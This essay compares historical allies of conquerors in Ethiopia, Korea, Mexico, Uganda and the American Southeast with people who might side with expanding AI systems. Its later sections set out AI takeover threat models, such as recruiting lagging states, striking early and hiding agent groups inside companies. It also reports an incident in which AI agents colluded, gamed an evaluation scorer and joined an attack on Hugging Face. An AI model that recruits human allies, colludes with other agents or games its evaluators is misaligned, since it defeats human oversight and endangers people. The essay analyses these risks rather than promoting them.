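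Japan has a weaker case. It needed Korea's ports and roads during the war with Russia, and holding them helped it win. But it fought the righteous armies mostly after that war, to keep a protectorate it had just imposed. In Taiwan it attacked the mountain peoples largely for camphor and land, when no foreign power was threatening the island. By March 1919 Russia was in a civil war and Japan was in no danger. The demonstrators in Korea had almost no weapons, and the police who shot them were protecting Japan's rule over Korea.

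## What happened to local groups that helped a stronger conqueror?

Menelik and Japan's leaders commanded their own armies but also relied on local people who chose to work for them. An Oromo general conquered much of the southwest for Menelik, the king of Jimma sent him soldiers, and a Korean society helped Japan in its war with Russia. These allies were junior partners, because the stronger side could decide what they received and for how long. In these and similar cases from Mexico, Uganda and the United States, some partners kept their rewards for generations and others lost them within months.

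### Gobana Dacche

Gobana Dacche (about 1821–1889) belonged to the Tulama, the Oromo of Shewa. Tafla's *Gobana Dachi* describes him as an aristocratic chief who supported Menelik voluntarily from 1865, when Menelik escaped from Emperor Tewodros's prison and took power in Shewa. According to an Oromo tradition, he was a ruler's son who had lost his home after his father's death and was reaping Menelik's fields when he won a riding contest in front of the king. If this is partly true, he had more to fear from poverty than from conquest. He seems to have had no formal agreement with Menelik. Menelik gave him titles, troops and land, and married one of his own daughters to Gobana's son. For a time, Menelik treated the couple's child as a possible heir.

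According to the same tradition, Gobana had only 62 guns on his first campaign, against the Gurage. In 1876 he acquired more than 1,000 Remingtons from Yohannes's army as it passed through his territory. Over the next two years he took the country around what is now Addis Ababa. Menelik made him a ras in 1878, and he went on to subdue most of the Oromo west, though not Kaffa. He also helped start the war with Gojjam that ended at Embabo. Oromo narrators said he pretended to rebel and demanded the Oromo lands Gojjam held, so that Menelik could at first support him in secret.

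According to Tafla, the Oromo came to recognise Gobana as their sole ruler, which made Menelik suspicious, and he restricted Gobana to governing Wallaga in the far west. Dechasa Abebe's biography, as summarised in a review by Ahmed Hassen, ends Gobana's "golden years" in about 1886. By then Menelik's armies had taken most of the southwest, so he had less need of a conquering general. But he still used Gobana, who beat a Mahdist force in Wallaga together with Moroda Bekere, the Oromo ruler of Leqa Naqamte. Tafla dates this victory to 1885, but most accounts put it in October 1888. If the later date is right, Menelik's fear of a popular general explains the demotion better than a lack of work for him.

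Gobana died in July 1889, a few months after Menelik claimed the imperial throne. The German broadcaster DW reports that Gobana had complained of a cold. The biography leaves open whether his death was an accident or someone at court had a part in it, but there is no firm evidence of murder.

Some Oromo criticised Gobana during his lifetime. *The Folk-Literature of the Galla*, a collection by the Italian scholar Enrico Cerulli whose title uses an old and now insulting name for the Oromo, includes a song by a man who served under Gobana against the Mahdists. The singer complained that Gobana made warriors carry flour, forbade them to kill prisoners and taxed the ransoms. He told Gobana, speaking of Menelik, "You have kept the throne for him, and you have put yourself down". An Arsi singer in the same collection asked Gobana to remember his origins and called on the Oromo in Darge's army to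 desert.

Gobana's defenders correctly say that Oromo groups had fought each other for centuries and had no common state for him to betray, but the Arsi song suggests that some people already expected Oromo to stand together. Some people see him as a founder of the country and others as a traitor, and *Christian Patriot or Oromo Traitor?* (Yates 2013) examines how people have used memories of him to support different versions of the Ethiopian state.

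### Abba Jifar II and the kingdom of Jimma

Abba Jifar II became king of Jimma, a Muslim Oromo state in the southwest, in 1878, when he was about seventeen. According to Lewis, in *Jefar II, Aba*, he agreed in 1884 to pay Menelik yearly tribute and help Menelik against other southern states, while Jimma would run its own internal affairs. A note in *The Folk-Literature of the Galla* concludes that he evidently feared the Amhara armies. He had good reason to accept Menelik's terms, since the neighbouring kingdoms of Limmu, Guma, Gera and Goma resisted and lost. Limmu suffered most, because Menelik's soldiers made it their garrison centre and stayed for years.

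Abba Jifar kept his side of the bargain by sending armies against his neighbours. Lewis writes that these armies helped conquer Kulo in 1889, Wolaita in 1894 and Kaffa in 1897. In return he kept control of Jimma's army, taxes, courts and markets, and for a while he also governed neighbouring Gera and Janjero. Jimma grew rich on trade, including trade in people captured in the southern wars, and Abba Jifar hired foreign craftsmen to work on his palace.

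Abba Jifar's arrangement with Menelik lasted until Abba Jifar died in 1932, 48 years after he made it. Menelik's conquests had ended by about 1900, so for most of that time Jimma was useful for its tribute and the order its king kept. By the early 1930s the government in Addis Ababa was centralising and could more easily send its own officials. In 1932 it also discovered that Abba Jifar's grandson and successor, Abba Jobir, had been writing to the Italians, who were looking for Ethiopians willing to rebel. The government imprisoned him for treason and took over the kingdom.

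Abba Jobir then became a junior partner of Italy. After the Italians took Addis Ababa in 1936, they freed him and made him sultan in the province of Galla-Sidamo, and he helped them hunt resistance fighters. The arrangement ended within about five years, when Italy lost Ethiopia.

Moroda of Leqa Naqamte also submitted to Menelik, and his son Kumsa inherited his position. But a peaceful surrender did not always protect people. In another Oromo tradition, the Leqa Wayo clan submitted to one of Menelik's commanders. He may have meant to keep his word, but he could not control his soldiers, who looted the clan's homes and killed a man named Bidaru. Bidaru's seventeen-year-old son, Bosara, took revenge by following the army and killing soldiers who strayed from it.

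### The Iljinhoe

The Iljinhoe began in August 1904, six months into the Russo-Japanese War. One of its leaders, Song Byeong-jun, had worked as an interpreter for the Japanese army. Another, Yi Yong-gu, brought in many followers of Donghak, the religious movement behind the 1894 peasant uprising. The Korean government had persecuted them for years, and they feared its officials more than they feared Japan. Members called themselves representatives of the people, refused taxes they thought unjust and hoped that Japanese influence would bring reforms the monarchy had blocked.

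The society's members gave Japan labour and political support. They helped build the railway towards the Manchurian border and carried supplies for the Japanese army. In November 1905, shortly before Japan imposed the protectorate, the society declared that Korea should entrust its foreign relations to Japan. Nobody knows how many Koreans it represented. One Japanese record puts its membership at about 800,000, while a Japanese survey in 1910 found about 90,000. The righteous armies killed many of the society's members for supporting Japan.

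Japan rewarded the society's leaders more than its members. Song became a government minister in 1907, but Japanese officials disliked the society's tax protests. The protests had been useful against the Korean government but became a problem once Japan took charge of collecting taxes.

On 4 December 1909 the Iljinhoe petitioned for a union of Korea and Japan. Yi Yong-gu seems to have hoped for something like a federation, in which Koreans would keep their own government. The Japanese cabinet had already approved annexation in July, so the petition did not change its decision, but it helped Japan claim that Koreans had consented. Japan annexed Korea on its own terms in August 1910 and dissolved the Iljinhoe that September, along with Korea's other political societies.

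The Japanese paid the society 150,000 yen to wind up its affairs, which came to less than two yen a member even on the lower count. Song received a noble title, and a higher one in 1920. Yi reportedly turned down a title, and he died in Japan in 1912 believing that the Japanese had deceived him. In 2006 a South Korean presidential committee named 120 people it suspected of collaborating with Japan, 27 of whom had belonged to the Iljinhoe.

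Japan had never agreed to a federation, so it did not clearly break a promise to the Iljinhoe. The society had given its support first and left the terms for later, when Japan no longer had to bargain with it.

### Tlaxcala under Spain

Tlaxcala, a state of perhaps 300,000 people in central Mexico, is an important exception to Kokotajlo's account of betrayed allies, in which he treats Cortés as a precedent for AI takeover. In 1519 it was surrounded by Aztec lands, and the Aztecs had long tried to absorb it and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. Its warriors fought Cortés that September but could not defeat him, and its leaders then chose to join him.

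Tlaxcala's bargaining power was greatest in the summer of 1520. The Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of their capital and killed hundreds of them, and the survivors reached Tlaxcala hungry and wounded. Aztec envoys offered the Tlaxcalans an alliance against the Spaniards. A young commander, Xicotencatl, wanted to accept, but the older rulers refused. Tlaxcalan witnesses later testified that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighbouring towns. No written agreement survives to confirm this, and the witnesses may have exaggerated the terms.

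The Tlaxcalans sheltered the Spaniards, helped them recover and supplied a large part of the army that took the Aztec capital in 1521. Their porters carried the timbers of thirteen small warships over the mountains to the lake around the city. Cortés hanged the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl for leaving the campaign.

Spain kept some of Cortés's promises. Tlaxcala did not gain the neighbouring towns, and it soon had to deliver maize to the crown every year. But in 1535 King Charles gave it the title of city and promised never to give it to a private Spanish lord, as he had given most other towns. A council of Tlaxcalan nobles ran local affairs. They sent several delegations to Spain to defend their privileges, and the delegations won further grants.

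In 1591 Spain needed the Tlaxcalans again, this time to settle its dangerous northern frontier. About 400 families founded six colonies there in return for land, exemption from tribute and the right to ride horses and carry arms. One colony, San Esteban de Nueva Tlaxcala, was next to the Spanish town of Saltillo and kept a separate government until 1834.

Conditions in Tlaxcala itself had worsened by then. Epidemics killed most of its people in the sixteenth century, Spanish landowners moved in, and from the 1590s the crown added taxes that its people considered a breach of the crown's promises. The Tlaxcalans still kept their council and many of their privileges until Mexico became independent in 1821.

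Huejotzingo, a town near Tlaxcala that also fought for Cortés, fared much worse than Tlaxcala did. In 1560 its council wrote to the king that it had to pay a crushing tribute even though it had helped the Spaniards and, unlike Tlaxcala, had never attacked them. Loyalty alone had earned Huejotzingo little. Tlaxcala was larger, had made itself indispensable to the Spaniards in 1520, and kept reminding the king of its help.

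### Buganda and the lost counties

Buganda, a kingdom on the northern shore of Lake Victoria, had competed for centuries with Bunyoro to its northwest. In the 1880s Bunyoro's king, Kabalega, built an army equipped with guns and backed one of the factions in a civil war in Buganda. The chiefs who won the war therefore had a dangerous neighbour when Britain arrived with very few soldiers.

Colonel Henry Colvile invaded Bunyoro in 1893 and 1894 with a few hundred Sudanese troops and a Ganda force of well over 10,000 men. In return, he promised Buganda all the land south of the river Kafu. Britain handed over the land, although most of the people there were Nyoro and it held the tombs of many Bunyoro kings.

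Britain needed the Ganda chiefs even more in 1897, when Buganda's king, Mwanga, rebelled and many of the Sudanese soldiers mutinied. The chiefs stayed loyal to the British. The agreement they signed with Britain in March 1900 confirmed the new borders, recognised the council of chiefs, and recognised the king for as long as he was faithful to the British monarch. It also gave the royal family and the chiefs about half of the kingdom's land, much of it as private property.

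Britain used Ganda chiefs to govern other peoples too. One of them, Semei Kakungulu, conquered much of what is now eastern Uganda with his own followers and expected to rule it as a king. In 1902, once British officers could take over, they removed him from power and gave him an estate. Like Gobana, he won territory for a ruler who then would not trust him with it. In 1907, chiefs in Bunyoro refused to work under Ganda officials. Britain deported the leaders of the protest but afterwards relied less on Ganda there.

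Buganda itself kept its position for much longer. In 1953 the governor, Andrew Cohen, exiled King Mutesa II, who was demanding that Buganda become independent separately from the rest of Uganda. The Ganda protested so strongly that Britain let him return two years later, but as a constitutional monarch.

The bargain broke down after 1962, when Britain left and could no longer protect the gains it had guaranteed to Buganda. Uganda's new constitution required a vote on the future of two of the counties, Buyaga and Bugangaizi. Buganda's government moved its own people in to influence the result, but only people who had lived there at independence could vote. In November 1964 they voted overwhelmingly to return to Bunyoro. The dispute helped turn Mutesa, by then Uganda's president, against the prime minister, Milton Obote. In 1966 Obote sent troops to attack Mutesa's palace, and a year later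 he abolished Uganda's kingdoms. Buganda's monarchy returned in 1993 with much less power.

### Jackson's Creek and Cherokee allies

In 1813 a civil war divided the Creeks, who lived in what are now Georgia and Alabama. One faction, the Red Sticks, wanted to resist American settlement and influence. Other Creeks, including the chiefs of the national council, had worked with the United States and feared that the Red Sticks would kill them. The Cherokees, further north, hoped that fighting for the United States would protect their own land.

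Andrew Jackson, a general from Tennessee, attacked the main Red Stick camp at Horseshoe Bend in Alabama on 27 March 1814. About 500 Cherokees and 100 Creeks fought beside his roughly 2,700 American troops. The Red Sticks had closed off a bend in the river with a strong log wall, which Jackson's cannon failed to break. Cherokees swam the river behind the camp and took the Red Sticks' canoes to bring men across. Their attack from the rear distracted the defenders while Jackson's troops stormed the wall. More than 800 Red Sticks died.

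Another American general, Thomas Pinckney, had set out terms that spring that would have the United States take land to cover the cost of the war but respect the claims of friendly Creeks. Jackson ignored these terms. In the Treaty of Fort Jackson on 9 August, less than five months after the battle, he took more than 20 million acres, about half of all Creek land, and much of it belonged to his allies. Nearly all the chiefs who signed had been on his side. When they protested, he answered that they should have seized the Shawnee leader Tecumseh when he visited them in 1811 and urged them to resist the United States.

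The Cherokees did slightly better at first. Jackson's treaty had taken land they also claimed, and in March 1816 the federal government recognised their claim to more than two million acres of it. The government also agreed to pay for damage American troops had done while crossing Cherokee country. Jackson objected, and by September he had negotiated another treaty in which the Cherokees gave up most of that land for a small payment.

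As president, Jackson signed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. The Cherokees had a written constitution by then, and in 1832 they won a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Neither Georgia nor Jackson acted on it. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees still in the Southeast and forced them west, and as many as 4,000 died.

The army removed most of the Creeks in 1836. That year more than 700 Creek men joined its war against the Seminoles in Florida, on a promise that their families could stay safely in Alabama until the men returned. Militiamen attacked the families' camps. The army then moved the families to the coast, where disease killed many of them while the men were still serving.

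### How long the bargains lasted

The table counts from the start of each partnership to the first clear loss of what the partner had gained or expected.

| Partner | Began | First clear loss | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobana Dacche | 1865 | About 1886, when Menelik limited his power | About 20 years |
| Jimma | 1884 | 1932, when the government took over the kingdom | 48 years |
| Iljinhoe | 1904 | 1910, when Japan dissolved it | 6 years |
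| Tlaxcala | 1519 | 1590s, when the crown added taxes | Over 70 years |
| Buganda | 1894 | 1953, when Britain exiled the king | 59 years |
| Allied Creeks | 1813 | 1814, when Jackson took their land | About 1 year |
| Cherokees | 1813 | 1816, when they lost land to Jackson | 3 years |

Some of these figures would change a lot with different end dates. Tlaxcala's bargain lasted about 300 years if it ended with Spanish rule, and Buganda's lasted 70 if it ended with the vote of 1964. The date for Gobana is the least certain, because it depends on how his biographer divides his life.

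### Did partners do well only while the conqueror needed them?

A simple explanation is that partners did well while the conqueror needed their soldiers, taxes or administrators, and badly once it did not. This would be an example of the commitment problem. Testing this explanation requires judging whether the conqueror needed a partner separately from how the partner fared. Otherwise any partner that kept its privileges would count as needed.

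The Iljinhoe fits this explanation well, because Japan had taken control of Korea's government before it dissolved the society. Buganda also fits for most of the colonial period. It got its best terms three years after a revolt and a mutiny had shown how much Britain relied on the chiefs, and Kakungulu lost his position when British officers could replace him. Jimma fits if the conqueror's needs include tribute as well as soldiers. But a conqueror can nearly always use more revenue, so a need for revenue can explain almost any bargain that lasted.

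Conquerors' treatment of local allies did not always depend on whether they still needed them. Jackson took the allied Creeks' land while the United States was still at war with Britain, whose agents were arming Red Sticks in Florida. He needed Native allies that autumn, and Creeks, Choctaws and others went on fighting for him. Gobana is another example if Menelik demoted him because he was so successful. Tlaxcala kept most of its privileges for two centuries after Spain had stopped needing its army in central Mexico.

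The conqueror's aims explain the Creek and Cherokee cases better. American settlers wanted to grow cotton on the land where the Creek and Cherokee lived, so these partners were in the way, however useful they were as soldiers. Britain wanted order and export crops in Uganda, where few British people settled, and it could get both by leaving the Ganda where they were. Menelik wanted tribute from Jimma, and Abba Jifar could collect it for him.

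Having their own government also seems to have helped local allies. Jimma, Tlaxcala and Buganda kept their rulers, courts and revenue, and their bargains lasted longer than the others. The Iljinhoe had members but no government, and Menelik could dismiss Gobana from his offices at will. But the Cherokees had a government and still lost their land.

Outside authorities protected partners only when doing so served their own interests. The Spanish king wanted to stop the conquistadors from becoming too powerful, so he had reason to keep Tlaxcala out of their control. The Supreme Court ruled for the Cherokees but could not enforce its ruling, and the president wanted the Cherokees removed.

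Most partners did better than neighbours who fought, at least for a time. Jimma escaped destruction, unlike Kaffa, and Buganda gained land while Bunyoro lost land and a large part of its population. The Creeks allied with the United States avoided the slaughter that the Red Sticks suffered at Horseshoe Bend, but both groups later faced removal. The Seminoles, who fought three wars against the United States, lost most of their people to death or removal, but a few hundred held out in the swamps of southern Florida and never left.

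## Would some people side with expanding AI systems against other people?

Tlaxcala and the Ganda chiefs each helped a conqueror against a neighbour they already feared. People could one day face a similar choice about AI. They might use obedient AI to gain power over others, much as Menelik used imported rifles, or they might serve as junior partners to expanding AI systems that have aims of their own. There is already some evidence about how people use obedient machines, but the case for the second possibility rests mostly on historical analogy and argument.

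### Obedient AI in human hands

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the first situation in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the government, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Refusals would matter much less if AI systems could do this work. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a system that a government later relies on. Or a few people in an AI company or a ministry might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

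Menelik still depended on other people to use his rifles. He needed about 80,000 men to carry them at Adwa, and many of those men followed regional lords who could have stayed at home. In Norway in 1942, the pro-German government of Vidkun Quisling ordered teachers to join a new Nazi-style union. Most refused. The police arrested about a thousand and sent several hundred to forced labour in the Arctic, but the schools could not run without teachers, so the government gave up the plan. It might have persisted if machines could have done the teaching.

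*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines follow instructions that people refuse. In the basic game, participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one US cent per point. Always reporting a six would earn 60 cents, while honest reports would earn 35 on average. About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest.

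Other participants had a machine report for them. About 75 percent wanted honest reports when they had to write a rule for each number, and about 50 percent did when they chose example data to train the machine. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. This first study had 597 participants. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the half who did behaved in much the same way. People were apparently more willing to cheat when they did not have to spell out how.

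In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human helpers and for AI models. They did not clearly ask the AI models for more cheating than they asked of the humans. About half of the human helpers whose instructions called for full cheating refused, although the experimenters paid them to follow instructions. The AI models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it.

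The refusals support the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, since a plotter who used machines would avoid one of the checks that human helpers provide. But seizing a government is very different from cheating for an extra 25 cents, and developers could train later models to refuse more often. The experiments also did not test the second situation, in which people must decide whether to serve a machine against other people, because a person gave the orders every time.

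The first situation could also turn into the second. In his 2020 essay on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo imagined a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to suppress those who don't. Menelik faced no such risk from his rifles themselves, but Italy, which had supplied many of them, tried to make Ethiopia a protectorate.

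### Takeover by winning allies

Kokotajlo argued that an AI system could take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. In a short talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror starts small, wins a battle and gains allies for the next one. Defeated rivals may join too, and others may join without a fight. Being the obvious leader to rally around helps, because each group will join more readily if it expects others to join.

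Nearly all of Cortés's soldiers were native allies, and the Spaniards' weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards also came close to destruction several times. Kokotajlo therefore thinks an AI system could win without miraculous inventions. Giving the people who fought on its side better rifle aiming, vehicle steering and coordination might be enough.

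When a listener asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, but he did not know how many had failed elsewhere. He had also picked his cases because they succeeded. After readers of his essay pointed to the role of disease, he limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence for dropping it is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, whose success neither plague nor civil war explains. Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 with the help of local allies.

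Another participant asked why no one has ever conquered the whole world, if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that messages take longer to cross a larger empire, more languages get in the way, and the conquerors become less united as their enemies become weaker and more distant. Distance and language would hinder AI systems much less than they hindered Spain. Whether such systems would stay united is harder to predict.

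A reader also objected to treating the local people as one group. Mexico had many hostile peoples looking for allies against the strongest local power, and Cortés was one more possible ally. Their choice was closer to balancing than to bandwagoning, since they joined a small force of newcomers against an empire they knew and feared. By analogy, fearing some other group of people more than an expanding AI system could be enough for people to help the system, even if they did not admire it or expect it to win.

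### Offers to countries that are falling behind

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, applied this reasoning to governments in Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. If the great powers distrust one another, he argued, those behind in AI may give up a great deal for access to the most advanced systems. An AI system that had escaped its owners could offer such a country technology to help it catch up, in return for control of workers, server farms and materials for building robots. Shulman mentioned North Korea, Russia and China as possible partners if the United States and its allies were in the lead.

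Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help AI systems build robot armies. He found it more plausible that a system would pose as a human group, perhaps a criminal gang that needed a server farm. Shulman answered that a system could make part of its offer easy to check by handing over something useful at once. It could also argue that it had never chosen the governments it was supposed to obey, and that it would give up little by treating its partners well afterwards. It could warn each country that another might accept if it refused.

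Suppose an AI system can approach ten countries one after another, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the system has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one partner. If the countries agreed in advance to refuse and to report any offer, their decisions would no longer be independent, and the chance that all ten refused could be much higher.

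Shulman also pointed to Cortés's local allies, whom the Spaniards later subjugated. He thought it plausible that "human factions trying to navigate things for themselves" would similarly do much of the work of subjugating humanity. A faction could contribute to this without wanting it, if it preferred an uncertain future as the AI systems' partner to what it expected from its human rivals.

### Why an AI system might act early

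The economist James Miller argues that an AI system might need human allies because it might have to act before it was powerful enough to conquer the world without them. Cortés was in a hurry because another European might have conquered Mexico first. Miller imagines several AI factions, all growing stronger compared with humans but at different speeds. The first to seize lightly defended data centres would gain a large advantage over its rivals, but it would also start a war with humans, possibly before it could be sure of winning.

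Suppose a faction has a 40 percent chance of winning if it acts today, but expects that chance to fall to 20 percent in a year because a rival is growing faster. It is better off acting today, even though it will probably lose. If human allies would raise its chance to 60 percent, it has good reason to offer them a lot. Human help would be worth much less to a faction that was already sure to win.

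Miller's argument assumes that developers have failed to give the systems aims that humans would accept, that there are several rival factions, that some of them foresee their own decline, and that none has pulled far ahead through a sudden leap in ability. Under these conditions, humans might also defeat the first attempt, as the Aztecs could have defeated Cortés. Miller adds that Cortés used terror to make groups submit, and that an AI faction unsure of winning might do the same, while one with overwhelming power would not need to.

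### Who would be tempted?

States falling behind their rivals have sometimes made bargains with partners they distrusted. After the First World War, the peace settlement barred Germany from having an air force or tanks. In the 1920s, Germany secretly trained pilots and tested tanks in the Soviet Union, which gained access to German technology in return. German generals and Soviet communists had very different aims, but both countries were outcasts and both benefited immediately from the deal. Germany still invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. A government today might accept a similar bargain with an AI system if it thought the alternative was permanent weakness, though it would have reason to wonder what a nonhuman partner might do to it.

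Firms might help an AI system without deciding to. French dealers who sold rifles to Menelik wanted profit and probably gave little thought to the Arsi or the Italians. A company that told its AI system to maximise profit, and did not ask how, would resemble the participants in the die-roll game who only had to set a dial. Competition would discourage companies from asking. Kokotajlo made an argument about the United States in the discussion under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a 2025 essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He argued that the country could build its forces so that they stayed safe even if a leading company's AI systems turned out to be untrustworthy. He expected that it would not, because doing so would slow it down in a race with China and because officials would already have decided to trust the systems.

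The historical evidence is strongest for factions out of power. The Donghak followers who joined the Iljinhoe feared Korea's officials more than they feared Japan. Quisling's party won only about 2 percent of the vote in Norway's 1936 election and governed because Germany had occupied the country. A party, rebel army or persecuted minority with little chance of winning by ordinary means would risk less than others by accepting outside help. Such a group would have less to offer an AI system than a state would, since it would have no large territory or power supply. But it might have members inside institutions that the system was trying to enter.

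Some people might help expanding AI systems because they would welcome rule by AI. In *European Tech Insights*, a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 percent of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that humans should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. Others have become attached to particular systems. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

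This is weak evidence that people would side with AI systems in a conflict. People who are tired of politicians may imagine an impartial adviser when they answer a survey about an algorithm in parliament. Sutton was not calling for attacks on anyone, and GPT-4o's users wanted a product back. A few committed supporters could still matter if some worked at a data centre or an AI company.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

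An AI system might also persuade people who at first had no reason to help it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a friendly chat about a non-political topic.

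The AI models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than people who had come through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The study also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI models beat them by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

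Speed and volume seem to explain the difference. In that experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Forty-three debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

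Among people who initially opposed a position, about 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who had talked to the various groups of humans. In another experiment, AI influenced what people did as well as what they said they believed. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

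Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with harmful aims could use persuasion on the people who are supposed to check them. This is a reasonable concern, since changing a few decisions in the right office could matter a great deal. But giving money to a well-known charity is very different from helping to conquer one's neighbours. The participants faced no danger, and no friends or rival AI model argued the other side. A government weighing an offer from an escaped system would probably consult many people, some of whom would want to refuse. The experiments make it seem more likely that an AI system could present its case well, but they did not test whether anyone would betray other people for it.

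### Would AI systems want human allies?

AI systems might prefer to deal only with one another, as European powers did when they divided Africa. In a comment on Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden warned that systems from different developers might all end up with aims that humans would reject, then cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Tom Davidson, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Finnveden, disagreed and asked why the systems would side with one another rather than with some human group. If even one AI faction joined the humans, it could expose all the others, and humans could openly offer it a reward.

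Finnveden favoured offering such deals but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected AI systems to find ways to communicate with one another, and thought humans were unlikely to credibly promise them a large share of future resources. Once the systems became capable enough, people might also be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth about the others.

Davidson replied that AI systems could communicate with humans at least as easily as with one another. He added that humans had courts and contracts, which could make promises more believable. A system planning to take power by lying and breaking the law, however, would give its fellow plotters good reason to distrust it. He compared this to revolutions, whose leaders often turn on one another once the old rules are gone.

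He added that the reward might not have to be large, because extra resources might be worth less to a system as it gained more. For example, if a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning everything and otherwise wins nothing, a system that values resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half of everything to stay out of it. If the value rises only with the square root of the amount, a guaranteed quarter is worth as much as the gamble, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. If the value levels off even faster, a much smaller share would be enough.

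Finnveden agreed about such systems but was more worried about ones that always wanted more. He expected AI systems plotting a takeover to make sure that each kept some bargaining power afterward and did not have to trust the others. He put the chance that people would make a generous offer below 50 percent, even if one could prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that very capable AI systems would eventually learn to make useful deals, while humans might not. He pointed out that only a few people would have to contribute, but Finnveden doubted that a few people could grant lasting rights or real bargaining power without a government behind them.

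Neither of them had evidence from AI systems that had faced such a choice. An incident a year later provided some evidence about cooperation among AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

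The agents mainly tried to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. One agent did much of the organising and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that agents often pressed one another to make these sacrifices and helped their peers even when they gained nothing for their own task.

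The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale without permission, and it counts against the idea that mutual distrust would always keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence that rival systems would do the same. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and the agents with impossible tasks all wanted the same thing and had no territory or resources to divide afterwards. No human group offered them a better deal, so the incident did not test Davidson's proposal.

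The agents also did not act as if they were at war with people. Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least one refused to take part because it considered the plan malicious; the forum edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes this case. The investigators studied only about a week of activity and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

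Those tools were AI agents too, and the investigators admitted that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers", as SC Magazine UK reported in *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations in lead-up to Hugging Face attack*. If AI systems that acted against people had the same weaknesses, they could benefit from human partners with better judgement, at least until their own improved. They would also need people to keep the power on and build new machines. Both needs would probably shrink over time, so an AI system would have the most reason to seek human allies early on.

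But those people might not know they were helping. Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company within about six months of the incident. The company could then hand over more and more of its work to them, including developing new models, until they controlled the company. Her forecast is a personal opinion about systems that did not yet exist. If she is right, the first human partners might be employees doing their ordinary jobs, and the agents would not have to offer them anything.

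### Reasons to expect solidarity

Walt found that threatened states usually ally against the threat, which suggests that most governments would resist an openly expanding AI system. Such a system would look powerful and aggressive, and computer networks would bring it close to every country at once. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States allied with the Soviet Union, whose government they had long distrusted, because Germany was the greater danger to all three.

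People also refuse to help an enemy even when they stand to lose by it. Most of Tigray's nobles refused to rebel against Menelik when Italy encouraged them to, although Tigray had been his rival for the throne. Norway's teachers refused without knowing that the government would give way. Half the human helpers in the die-roll experiments gave up money rather than cheat for someone else. Many people would surely find it harder to side with a machine against their own families and country than to overstate a die roll.

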